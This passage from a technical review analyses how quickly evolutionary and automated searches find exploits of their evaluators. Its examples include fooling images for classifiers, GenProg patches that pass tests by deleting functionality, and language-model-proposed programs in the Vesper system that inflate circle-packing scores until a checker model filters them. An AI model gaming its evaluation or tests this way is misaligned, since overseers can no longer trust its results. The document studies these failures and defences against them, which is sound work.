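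Günter Rudolph defines the *takeover time* as the expected number of iterations before a population consists entirely of copies of its best member, starting from one copy. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, introduced the idea in 1991 and derived a standard result for tournaments. A tournament copies an inferior candidate only if all *s* entrants are inferior. If inferior candidates make up a share *Q* of one generation, they make up *Q*ˢ of the next. In a population of *N*, their share starts at 1 − 1/*N*, and it falls to 1/*N* after about

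(ln *N* + ln ln *N*) / ln *s* generations.

With 500 candidates, takeover takes about 12 generations with tournaments of two and five with tournaments of five. This adds little to a 200-generation wait. It matters much more for the exploit with three rewarded steps, which could take longer to spread than the six generations needed to find all three changes.

Proportionate selection, in which each candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, can be far slower. If scores are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 3,100 generations for the best candidate to take over a population of 500, because that candidate barely outscores the next best. By their equations, an exploit that scores ten times as much as every other candidate would take over in five or six generations. They caution that all these figures describe selection alone,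 with no mutation or recombination.

The program that deleted the answer files raised the whole population's scores without a takeover. It arose in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Lehman and colleagues report that once the files were gone, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that program and all its peers, though the program had not been copied once. A researcher who dated the exploit by the jump in scores would have been nearly right about when it first occurred, but could easily have blamed a harmless program.

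Detection has no comparable formula because it depends on when somebody looks and what they check. A researcher who inspects only the final result can't detect an exploit until the run ends, even if the exploit took over in the tenth generation.

### Proven running times

Runtime analysis, a branch of computer science, replaces these rough calculations with theorems. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Doerr and Neumann, 2020), it usually measures how many candidates an algorithm evaluates on average before it first produces the best one. The algorithm studied is usually a very simple one called the (1+1) EA. It copies a string of *L* bits, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*L*, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as high.

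| Problem | How the score behaves | Growth of the average wait | Evaluations for 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Rises with every correct bit | *L* log *L* | About 440 |
| LeadingOnes | Counts correct bits from the start up to the first error | *L*² | About 2,100 |
| Jump, gap of three | Rises until the last three bits have to change together | *L*³ | About 320,000 |
| Needle | Flat except at the single best string | 2ᴸ | About 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
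| Trap | Rises along a path away from the best string | *L*ᴸ | Roughly 10⁸⁵ |

The OneMax figure uses a precise formula quoted in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018). The results for Jump, Needle and Trap appear in the review of earlier work in Doerr's *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020). The step-by-step sum of waits is a simple form of the fitness-level method, which *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Ingo Wegener.

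On Needle, evolution is slower than random sampling. Random sampling finds the best string after 2ᴸ attempts on average, and the (1+1) EA needs about 1.58 times as many. About 37% of its mutations flip no bits, so it evaluates the same string again, and selection can't guide the search because all the other strings have the same score. Evolution's advantage over random sampling depends entirely on score differences among the strings it tries before reaching the best one.

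Trap is a good model of a harmful exploit. In this model, the intended solution is the isolated best string, and the exploit is at the top of the slope that leads away from it. The search climbs to the exploit about as fast as it solves OneMax, within a few hundred evaluations for 50 bits, and then almost never leaves. The formula for competing targets does not predict this, because under random sampling the two strings would be equally likely to be found first.

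Conversely, if scores rise gradually toward the intended solution and the exploit is an isolated point with no such rise leading to it, the search will probably finish its task without ever producing the exploit. Thousands of successful runs can therefore fail to reveal a serious flaw in the evaluator.

### Where real evaluators break the assumptions

These theorems cover more idealized problems than those in the anecdotes. Doerr and Neumann acknowledge that the mathematical results often apply to more restricted settings than experiments do. Several of the usual assumptions fail for real evaluators.

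The basic results assume that the scoring rule never changes, but researchers repair their evaluators and game players face new opponents. *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) analyses a version of OneMax in which the bits' weights keep changing but a one is always better than a zero. If the algorithm flips fewer than about 2.77 bits per copy on average, it still finishes in time proportional to *L* log *L*. Above that threshold the time grows exponentially, so a small increase in the mutation rate can make an easy target impractical to reach.

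Most of the theorems also assume that a candidate gets the same score every time. The final Q*bert network triggered its bug in only eight of 30 games. An exploit that works that rarely takes almost four times as long to appear in the scores as one that always works, and selection may discard it after one unlucky game. Heavy noise in the scores also slowed the ordinary progress of small populations by several orders of magnitude in simulations reported in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026). Doerr proved that several simple algorithms still solve problems such as OneMax in at most exponential time when most evaluations are noisy, but random sampling also takes exponential time.

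Tied scores also make the time to a first exploit hard to analyse. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) notes that the vast majority of runtime analyses concern problems without large plateaus, which are regions where many neighbouring candidates have the same score. A test suite that counts passed tests routinely creates such plateaus, because most edits to a program leave the count unchanged. The time to a first exploit then depends on how the search moves among candidates with equal scores, which theorists understand much less well.

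Some theorems are also too loose to serve as forecasts. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), language-model agents invented evolutionary algorithms and proved limits on their running times in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For one step-by-step problem with *L* bits, an agent proved that its algorithm needs at most 4(*L* + 1)(*L* + 2)² evaluations. For 50 bits, that is about 550,000, whereas a nearly identical algorithm is known to need about 1,700. The proof is correct, but the limit is more than 300 times too high. The agent later proved a much tighter limit for a similar algorithm.

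The largest gap is that nobody knows *p*, *q* or *k* for an exploit that nobody has imagined. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, raised the same problem in a commentary on the Avida experiment. Researchers can use population genetics to predict how a population will change, but they must already know which variants mutation can reach and how fit each one is. Once an exploit has turned up, a researcher can estimate *p* by generating many random mutants of the starting candidates and counting how many use it. The estimate holds only near those candidates, and for *p* = 0.00001, collecting ten examples takes about a million evaluations.

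## How quickly did evolution fool image classifiers?

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a well-known experiment that varied both the evaluator and the encoding, and it reports how many generations the exploits took. The experiment evolved images and scored them with neural networks that classify pictures. Such a network gives each image a confidence for every class, and the confidences add up to 100%. For each class, the search looked for the image with the highest confidence in that class.

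The researchers hoped for recognisable pictures, but they got static that a network labelled as a motorcycle and abstract patterns that it labelled as a starfish or a baseball, often with more than 99% confidence. They call these *fooling images*. They are exploits because they score highly even though a person would not recognise the labelled objects in them.

The experiments used two classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet reads handwritten digits. It was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images, and misreads fewer than 1% of new digits. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, and its top choice is wrong for about 43% of new ones. For both classifiers, the search used MAP-Elites, which kept the best image found so far for each class.

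### Two ways to encode an image

The *direct* encoding stores the value of every pixel separately. A digit image takes 784 numbers, and an ImageNet image takes 196,608, three for each pixel's colour. The search began with random noise. Each number had a 10% chance of changing in each copy, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations.

The other encoding is a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour. The program runs it for every pixel to draw the image. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right of the image symmetrical, because the curve has the same height at equal distances on either side of its centre. Passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes a pattern repeat from top to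 bottom.

Mutation alters the nodes, their functions and the connections between them, so a single mutation can change the whole picture. For example, it can double the number of stripes, which would take thousands of coordinated changes if each pixel were changed separately. The networks start with no intermediate nodes and gain them over time, so the search tries simple patterns first.

CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these often fits the name the breeder chose. But such pictures are rare, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes most images that CPPNs can draw as "uninterpretable blobs", although Picbreeder's users found thousands of interesting ones. The search could therefore have found the intended solutions, but fooling images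 may have been far more common.

### How long the fooling images took

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Confidence reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 10 digits | Pixels | Fewer than 50 | At least 99.99% for every digit |
| LeNet, 10 digits | CPPN | "A few" | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 classes | Pixels | 20,000 | Median of 21.59% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 classes | CPPN | 5,000 | Median of 88.11% |

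The digit results put an upper limit on how long evolution took to find a very confident exploit. The CPPNs were faster, but "a few" generations is too vague to calculate how many times faster.

The ImageNet results give the confidence after a fixed number of generations, so they don't show how quickly evolution reached a given confidence. The medians cover the 1,000 classes and five runs. The CPPN median is about the same as AlexNet's median confidence in real photographs that it classifies correctly (86.7%). The pixel search did much worse overall but exceeded 99% confidence for 45 classes, so its first confident exploit came before generation 20,000, though the exact point is unreported.

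*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeats the ImageNet experiment and reports that the original used 400 images per generation. That makes 2 million evaluations for a CPPN run and 8 million for a pixel run, or 2,000 and 8,000 per class. If the digit runs also used 400 images per generation, 50 generations would be 20,000 evaluations.

The computing time differed even more. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune say in *Fooling Code* that 200 generations on digits take about five minutes on a four-core computer, whereas 5,000 generations on ImageNet took them about four days on 128 cores. That is about a third of a core-hour for digits and roughly 12,300 core-hours for ImageNet.

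The pixel search also did less searching than its 20,000 generations suggest. Under the published mutation schedule, copies made after generation 15,000 differed from their parents in, on average, fewer than one of their 196,608 numbers. In the last thousand generations, only about one copy in 27 differed at all. The final quarter of the run could hardly have raised the median, and a slower decline in the mutation rate might have given a better result.

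### Why the classifiers were easy to fool

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that classifiers can be fooled because they learn boundaries that divide all possible images among their classes, including images unlike any they were trained on. The region classified as "starfish" may be much larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish, and an image deep inside that region can be classified with high confidence even if it is far from any photograph. They suggest that a model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount such images, but in 2014 no model of that kind worked well enough on ImageNet to test the idea.

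The search is much more likely to produce an exploit than a recognisable object. It also gets a reward for partial progress, because the classifier's confidence is a continuous score.

Gupta and colleagues tested that second point with an even simpler search, called SPOOF. It starts with a black image, sets one colour channel of one randomly chosen pixel to a random value, and keeps the change only if the target class's confidence rises. Every step towards a fooling image therefore has to raise the score. After 50,000 evaluations per class, AlexNet's median confidence was 96.85%, and the search had changed only about 2% of the pixels. The mean over all classes was lower, at 75.42%, so the search still did poorly on a substantial minority of them.

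### Attempts to harden the classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tried to repair the digit classifier by adding an eleventh class for fooling images. They trained a new network with 6,000 of these images, evolved more images to fool it, added 1,000 of those to the training set, and repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks, counting the original. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the last network's training data.

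Each attack used CPPNs and ran for 200 generations. The median confidence was 99.99% against the original network and 99.15% against the fifteenth. It fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose again after each. All 14 retrained networks had lower medians than the original, so retraining may have delayed the exploits a little. The paper does not report how many generations each attack needed, which would settle the question.

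Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The researchers trained a new network with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class had. Median confidence after a further CPPN attack fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They found no protection without that imbalance. They report only one round of retraining for ImageNet.

The new network seems to have learned the style of CPPN images. When the researchers showed it 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it rejected some of the pictures that the search was meant to produce. Its resistance to CPPN images also does not show that it would resist images made with another encoding.

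Gupta and colleagues obtained much weaker protection when they retrained AlexNet in a similar way. The median for CPPN images fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. The difference may be because they adjusted only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained the entire network for about ten days.

Their results for another classifier, ResNet-50, show that a repair can be narrow. When they retrained it on images from the pixel search, that search's median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. But when they retrained it on SPOOF's images, SPOOF still reached 99.72% with three times its original budget.

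Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the confidences of three networks, AlexNet, the similar CaffeNet and the more different GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average that high requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three. The median over all classes was 65.2%, which doesn't show that all three were fooled, because two networks with confidence near 100% could produce it even if the third's was almost zero.

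The ensemble probably helped because fooling images only partly carry over between networks. When the researchers trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, an average of 64% of the images evolved for one got the same top label from the other. The figure was about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. A search against an ensemble therefore has to find features that the networks share, and three very different networks might have been harder to fool than this ensemble.

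### How much the encoding and evaluator explain

In the original ImageNet result, CPPNs reached four times the median confidence of the other encoding in a quarter of the generations, which looks like strong evidence that they find exploits faster. Gupta and colleagues reproduced that gap, then gave both encodings 50,000 evaluations per class and tested two newer classifiers. The table gives their median confidences, with evaluations per class in the headings.

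| Classifier | CPPN, 2,000 | Pixels, 8,000 | CPPN, 50,000 | Pixels, 50,000 | SPOOF, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

With the larger budget, the two encodings performed almost equally well on AlexNet. The pixel search could fool it but needed more evaluations. Gupta and colleagues increased the population and the number of generations together, so their results do not show which change was responsible.

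The CPPNs' advantage also depends on whether time is measured in evaluations or hours. Drawing an image with a CPPN takes much more computation than changing pixels. In this implementation, 50,000 evaluations per class on AlexNet took 74 hours with CPPNs and under two hours with pixels. The pixel search reached 99.91% in less time than the CPPN search took to reach 90.81%.

It is harder to say why the digit classifier was so much easier to fool than AlexNet. The two differ in training data, architecture, image size and number of classes. Because AlexNet has more classes, an image's average confidence per class is only 0.1%, compared with 10% for the digit classifier, so the search has much further to go. The pixel search also had 250 times as many numbers to adjust for AlexNet. The experiment changed all of these at once, and any of them could account for much of the difference.

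AlexNet was unusually hard to fool on its 130 or so classes of dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network had seen more images of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Alternatively, an image that looks like one breed may also raise the confidence for similar breeds, and because the total is fixed at 100%, no single breed gets a high score. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but the first would make more training data a defence against exploits, and the second would make finer classes a defence.

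The comparison by Gupta and colleagues better isolates the effect of the classifier, because all three networks sort the same photographs into the same 1,000 classes. At 8,000 evaluations per class, the pixel search reached a median of 26% on AlexNet, 29% on ResNet-50 and 95% on ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a *vision transformer*, a more recent design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. It classifies ordinary photographs well but was the easiest to fool with pixels, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how quickly a search will fool an evaluator.

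The choice of search algorithm may matter less, but the evidence is limited. Nguyen and colleagues report that using MAP-Elites instead of evolving images for one class at a time did not affect their results, but they do not show the data. They also call MAP-Elites more computationally efficient, so the two methods may have produced similar images with different amounts of computation. *Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (2024) describes a similar comparison in which CPPNs generated sounds for an audio classifier. Single-class runs scored about as well as MAP-Elites on ten selected classes, though their results varied widely.

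### What counts as an exploit

The search selected images only for high confidence, so an image was an exploit only if people could not recognise the intended object in it. In most cases the researchers made that judgment themselves. Some of their images resemble the intended object, including a chain-link fence, a bagel and a computer keyboard, and others become recognisable once the viewer knows the label. Counting every high-confidence image as an exploit would therefore somewhat overstate the total.

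In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune used CPPNs to evolve coloured 3D objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences together, so an object had to score well from all six. Their longest runs took 2.5 million evaluations. In the more successful one, about 18% of the classes had an object with an average confidence above 85%.

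They then asked 23 people to rank three images by how well each resembled a named object. One image had scored high for that object, one had scored moderately for it, and one had scored high for a different object. The unrelated image never came first in the combined rankings, so the high scores usually reflected some real resemblance. But the test sampled only classes in which evolution had done well, and an image could rank first without looking much like the object. The score also improved when the background colour could evolve, although the background isn't part of the object.

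How long evolution takes to find an exploit also depends on the confidence threshold. This kind of classifier divides its confidence among its classes even when an image shows nothing, so random static always gets a top label. If any wrong top label counted as an exploit, the first random image would usually qualify. At a threshold of 99.99%, the search takes up to 50 generations for digits and may take longer than the whole run for many ImageNet classes.

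### Newer vision models

Newer classifiers can still be fooled this way. SPOOF, which uses no population, crossover or CPPN, reached a median confidence of 95% on ViT-B/16 after 13,700 evaluations per class. This is one of the few published figures for how many evaluations a blind search needs to reach a fixed threshold.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches any caption. They searched for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings, and scored each candidate by its worst match. After 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or about 558,000 evaluations, they had an image that scored about 0.33 for most of the titles. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles.

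This search did not need access to CLIP's internals, but it was less blind than SPOOF. A trained image generator turned each candidate into a picture, and the search method, CMA-ES, used earlier scores to choose which directions to sample next. The 558,000 evaluations cover the whole run, so the image may have begun to beat some of the paintings much earlier.

ViT-B/16 and CLIP date from 2020 and 2021, so these counts are not estimates for the much larger multimodal models of 2026.

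## Does a more thorough evaluator delay exploits?

Adding a check to an evaluator rules out the exploits that fail it, so each draw is less likely to be an exploit and blind search takes longer, on average, to find one. The added time can be enormous or negligible, depending on how common the remaining exploits are.

Suppose two evaluators have 51 loopholes each, and in both, one candidate in 1,000 exploits the most common loophole. In evaluator A, only one candidate in a million exploits any of the other 50. In evaluator B, one candidate in 2,000 exploits each of the other 50. A programmer then closes the most common loophole in both.

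| | Average wait before the repair | Average wait after it | Chance of an exploit in 30,000 evaluations after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 999 evaluations | 1,000,000 evaluations | 3% |
| Evaluator B | 38 evaluations | 40 evaluations | Almost 100% |

If each loophole counts as one way of failing, the repair raises coverage by the same amount in both evaluators. But the search then takes a thousand times as long to find an exploit in A, and only about 4% longer in B. Coverage therefore predicts delay poorly unless it gives more weight to the failures that the search reaches easily.

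A new check can also make the exploits it leaves open harder or easier to reach. If the check rejects half-built exploits, the search has to make several changes at once. But if the score counts passed tests, an extra test can create an intermediate step towards an exploit, because selection can now reward a candidate for passing that test alone.

### Test suites as evaluators

The best measurements come from automated program repair, where the evaluator is a suite of tests. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the result, and at least one test fails because of the bug. GenProg makes random edits that delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the program, and scores each variant by a weighted count of the tests it passes. It stops when a variant passes every test or time runs out. It concentrates its edits on code that the failing tests run, so it isn't completely blind,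 but it can't predict which edit will help.

Researchers in this field call a patch *plausible* if it passes every test and *correct* if it fixes the bug. A plausible but incorrect patch is an exploit.

GenProg's best-known exploit came from an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs, where the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the evaluator limited each program's processor time to stop endless computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses almost no processor time.

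In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) describes a case in which one extra test stopped an exploit. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, had given GenProg five tests for a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. None of the tests checked that ordinary POST requests still worked, so GenProg removed POST handling. After the researchers added a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Weimer suggests asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. Random edits easily produce such programs, so checks against them are likely to delay exploits more than checks against elaborate failures.

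### How many passing patches were wrong

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined those patches, and those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They reran the tests, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and then judged whether each passing patch fixed the bug.

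| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Share of plausible patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs.

Most of the 414 patches were not even plausible, because the tests checked less than their users believed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output. For the programming language PHP, the patched version also ran the script that judged it, and some patches passed by crashing that script in a way that registered as success.

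Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a statement or block, or to making a function or the whole program stop early. Often the only test that exercised a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so deleting the feature's code removed the failure without making any other test fail. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files.

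Qi and colleagues then strengthened the evaluator by repairing the faulty test scripts and adding tests that exposed the incorrect patches. They reran GenProg on every combination of bug and random seed that had produced an incorrect patch. These runs produced 13 new patches, for two bugs, and all 13 were wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to catch those, another round of runs produced no patches.

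The number of incorrect patches fell from 409 to 13 to zero, which is the clearest evidence that better checks can delay exploits past the end of a run. However, the researchers had seen the earlier exploits when they wrote the new tests, so the tests were unusually well targeted.

The stronger tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches either. Qi and colleagues give two possible reasons. GenProg may have been unable to express the right repairs. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained only three of those patches. Or its search may have been too inefficient. Most of the faulty programs failed just one test at the start, so the score could hardly rise until a candidate passed every test, which left almost no intermediate improvements to select. RSRepair, which samples patches at random, reportedly needed fewer trials than GenProg.

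### The share of wrong patches and the speed of finding one

Most of the plausible patches a search finds can be wrong even if it finds them slowly. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs with a weak test suite end in a plausible patch, and 360 of those patches are wrong. With a stronger suite, 40 of 1,000 runs end in a plausible patch, and 36 are wrong. The share of wrong patches is 90% in both cases, but exploits are ten times rarer with the stronger suite.

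The share estimates *p*ₑ/(*p*ₑ + *p*ₛ) from the earlier formula for competing targets, which is the chance that the search reaches an exploit before an intended solution. GenProg produced 105 wrong patches and five correct ones, which suggests that exploits were about 21 times as easy to reach on these bugs. This ratio doesn't measure how quickly the search found them, because a search that took a hundred evaluations could produce the same ratio as one that took a million.

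Other studies of program repair mostly report the share of test-passing patches that are incorrect. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites an estimate of 73% to 81% on two sets of C programs. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), three systems attempted 224 bugs, and most of the patches that passed the tests were incorrect. One system, Nopol, constructs patches by logical analysis instead of random editing, but it also produced patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

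Qi and colleagues provide some information about speed with Kali, a system they built that only removes functionality. Kali tries a list of possible deletions in a fixed order and stops at the first one that passes every test. For 24 of the 105 bugs, it found a passing patch that was wrong. No list had more than 1,700 entries, so each of these exploits took at most 1,700 evaluations. The searches lasted between 2.4 minutes and just under four hours. A blind search through the same deletions would probably take longer, because Kali orders its list by how likely each statement is to be involved in the bug and never tries an entry twice.

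*On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) compares 16 Java repair systems by how many candidate patches each one generates before one passes the tests. In runs where that patch was wrong, the same count would give the time to first exploit. Runs that reached a correct patch first would count as censored.

### What happens as the test suite grows

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues deliberately varied the test suite. They used 778 faulty programs that students wrote for six small assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the specification and another that was mostly generated by a tool called KLEE, which analysed a model solution. The researchers gave the repair systems tests from one suite and judged the patches with the other.

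For each program, they drew samples of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructor's tests, keeping the proportion of passing and failing tests constant. They attempted each combination 20 times with different seeds, for a total of 62,240 runs per system. GenProg found a patch that passed its tests in 25.9% of runs, and TrpAutoRepair, an earlier name for RSRepair, did so in 31.1%. The median patch from either system passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

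Patches passed more of the held-out tests when the system had seen a larger sample. The trend was statistically significant for both systems, but Smith and colleagues note that none of the relationships they found explained much of the variation. The trend also includes only runs that ended in a passing patch, so it can't show how much longer the search took to find one.

The origin of the tests had a much larger effect. The generated suites contained 53 tests and the instructor's contained 42, yet patches made with the generated suites did considerably worse on tests the system had not seen. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers had to judge the two groups of patches with different suites. It still suggests that a smaller set of well-chosen tests can rule out more exploits than a larger one.

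Results for larger programs are weaker. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) evaluated four repair systems on 357 bugs from five large Java projects. Larger test suites were associated with better patches and higher-coverage suites with worse ones, but both effects were extremely small. In software testing, coverage usually means the share of the code that the tests run, which is different from evaluator coverage. A script that runs an entire program but checks only its exit code, as the libtiff scripts do, covers a lot of code but detects very few failures.

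*Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019) tested GenProg with generated suites of 10, 20 and 30 tests. With larger suites, GenProg repaired fewer programs, but its patches scored better on a separate validation suite. Both results suggest fewer exploits per attempt. A larger suite also takes longer to run, so the delay can be proportionally longer when measured in hours than in evaluations.

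### Repeated repairs

In some of the cases collected by Lehman and colleagues, the evaluator needed more than one repair. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They evaluated each arrangement with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point, which the model scored as very low in energy. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search found very low energies by breaking a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration, so nobody knows how many more repairs the model needed.

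Krcah's first repair also led to a second exploit, in which somersaulting poles replaced the towers. Ofria needed two repairs to stop his organisms from evading their test. Lehman and colleagues give no times between exploits in any of the three cases, so we can't tell whether the later ones took longer to find.

In the simplest model, a more thorough evaluator should delay exploits. A search tends to find the most common exploit first, and closing it leaves the rarer ones. With three exploits that occur once in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 candidates, the average wait is about 900 evaluations at first. Closing the most common exploit raises the wait to about 9,100 evaluations, and closing the next raises it to 100,000.

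In the model, a repair only removes exploits, but Krcah's repair created one. He began to score the height of the block that had started lowest, which rewarded swinging a foot into the air, a move that had gained nothing before. A repair that changes what the score measures can therefore make the next exploit come sooner than the last.

The model also assumes that each search starts from scratch. If Ofria let the same organisms keep evolving, they began each round with everything they had gained in the last. An exploit many mutations away from the original ancestor might have been only one or two away from these organisms.

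Even exact dates for these three cases would not settle the question, because waiting times vary so much. If the second exploit takes twice as long as the first on average, it will still take less time in about one case in three. A useful comparison would need many runs before and after each repair, as in the GenProg experiment. The repeated attacks on retrained image classifiers came close to this, but the researchers did not report how long each attack took.

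Many repairs in the collection apparently worked the first time. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune randomised the order of food and poison, which stopped their networks from exploiting the alternation. After the developers of the video game NERO fixed a bug that let robots climb walls, the robots learned to walk around them. Cheney and colleagues changed their simulator in three ways at once after their soft robots learned to bounce out of the ground. Stories with several failed repairs are more entertaining, so they may be overrepresented.

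### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

An evaluator can also apply a second check after scoring a candidate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that does this. Language models propose changes to programs, and a separate model reads the code of each scored candidate to decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars the candidates it judges to be exploits from becoming parents.

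The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known solutions score about 2.636. When the stronger of two models proposed the changes and there was no second check, the highest recorded score exceeded ten billion, which is geometrically impossible. With the check, every top score was believable. The check flagged about 8% of candidates in one configuration and 17% in another, where the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's candidates.

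The check does little to delay the first exploit, since the model can still write one at any time, but it prevents that exploit from having descendants. If an exploit takes several steps and the checker recognises the early ones, the search can no longer build on them, which could greatly delay the exploit.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the stronger model's results, but their best scores don't support this. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 whether or not the search used the check. With the database, the best score was slightly lower in the runs that used the check. The check used part of a fixed token budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. Each configuration had only two runs. The researchers could also remove the exploits from the unchecked runs afterwards, because any score above 3 was obviously wrong. On a problem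 with no known limit, that rule would not be available, and the check could be much more useful.

### Exploits that the evaluator never meets

A search may also find no exploit because its environment contained none. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with reward functions, the rules that reward a learning agent for what it does. Each candidate was a set of 12 numbers that determined an agent's reward for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box, and how soon each event would be rewarded again. The evaluator trained agents with each candidate on two small grid-world tasks and measured how well they learned.

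Two search methods used a total of 1,560 training runs. Metoyer then used the best reward found by one of them, CMA-ES, to train new agents on one of the same tasks. Half of the agents had an extra action that immediately gave them whatever reward was still available. Without that action, all 20 agents solved the task, and their average success rate over training was 0.829. With it, only four of 20 solved the task, and the average rate fell to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents trained on the task reward alone.

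The reset action did not exist during the search, so the evaluator could not penalize candidates for being vulnerable to it. A longer search in the same environment would therefore not have helped. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. The experiment did not include this step and tested only one reward on one task, so it does not show whether the search could have found a resistant reward.

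### Is a long delay enough?

A general objection to relying on better evaluators is that they can never be complete. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg. Tests describe only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to write a program that passes them and fails elsewhere.

But every search has a limited budget, and an exploit that would take far longer to find will probably not appear. Evaluator A still had 50 loopholes after its repair, but a run of 30,000 evaluations had only a 3% chance of finding any of them. To keep the chance below 5% for a run of that length, fewer than about one in 585,000 candidates can contain any of the remaining exploits.

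Showing that an evaluator meets this standard takes a lot of evidence. A researcher would need 59 full runs without an exploit to be 95% confident that the chance per run is below 5%. The budget also has to include every search that uses the evaluator. If 100 teams each run a search with a 3% chance of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one team finds one is about 95%.

The requirement is easier to meet if the search stops at the first perfect score, because exploits then only need to take longer to find than the intended solution. Delaying exploits doesn't help if the search can't reach the intended solution at all, as in the GenProg reruns that found nothing.

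An incomplete evaluator may also be good enough if the failures it misses rarely matter in practice. Le Goues and colleagues recall an experiment with a web server that ran a vulnerable version of PHP. GenProg's patch closed the security hole but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share whose results changed was not statistically different from zero.

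That argument is weaker when someone is looking for the failure. One of the libtiff patches that Qi and colleagues examined removed a faulty check for numbers too large to store, which brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run their own code. Ordinary image files would seldom trigger the vulnerability, so a replay of past use could easily miss it, but an attacker would trigger it on purpose.

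## Does a more expressive search space bring exploits sooner?

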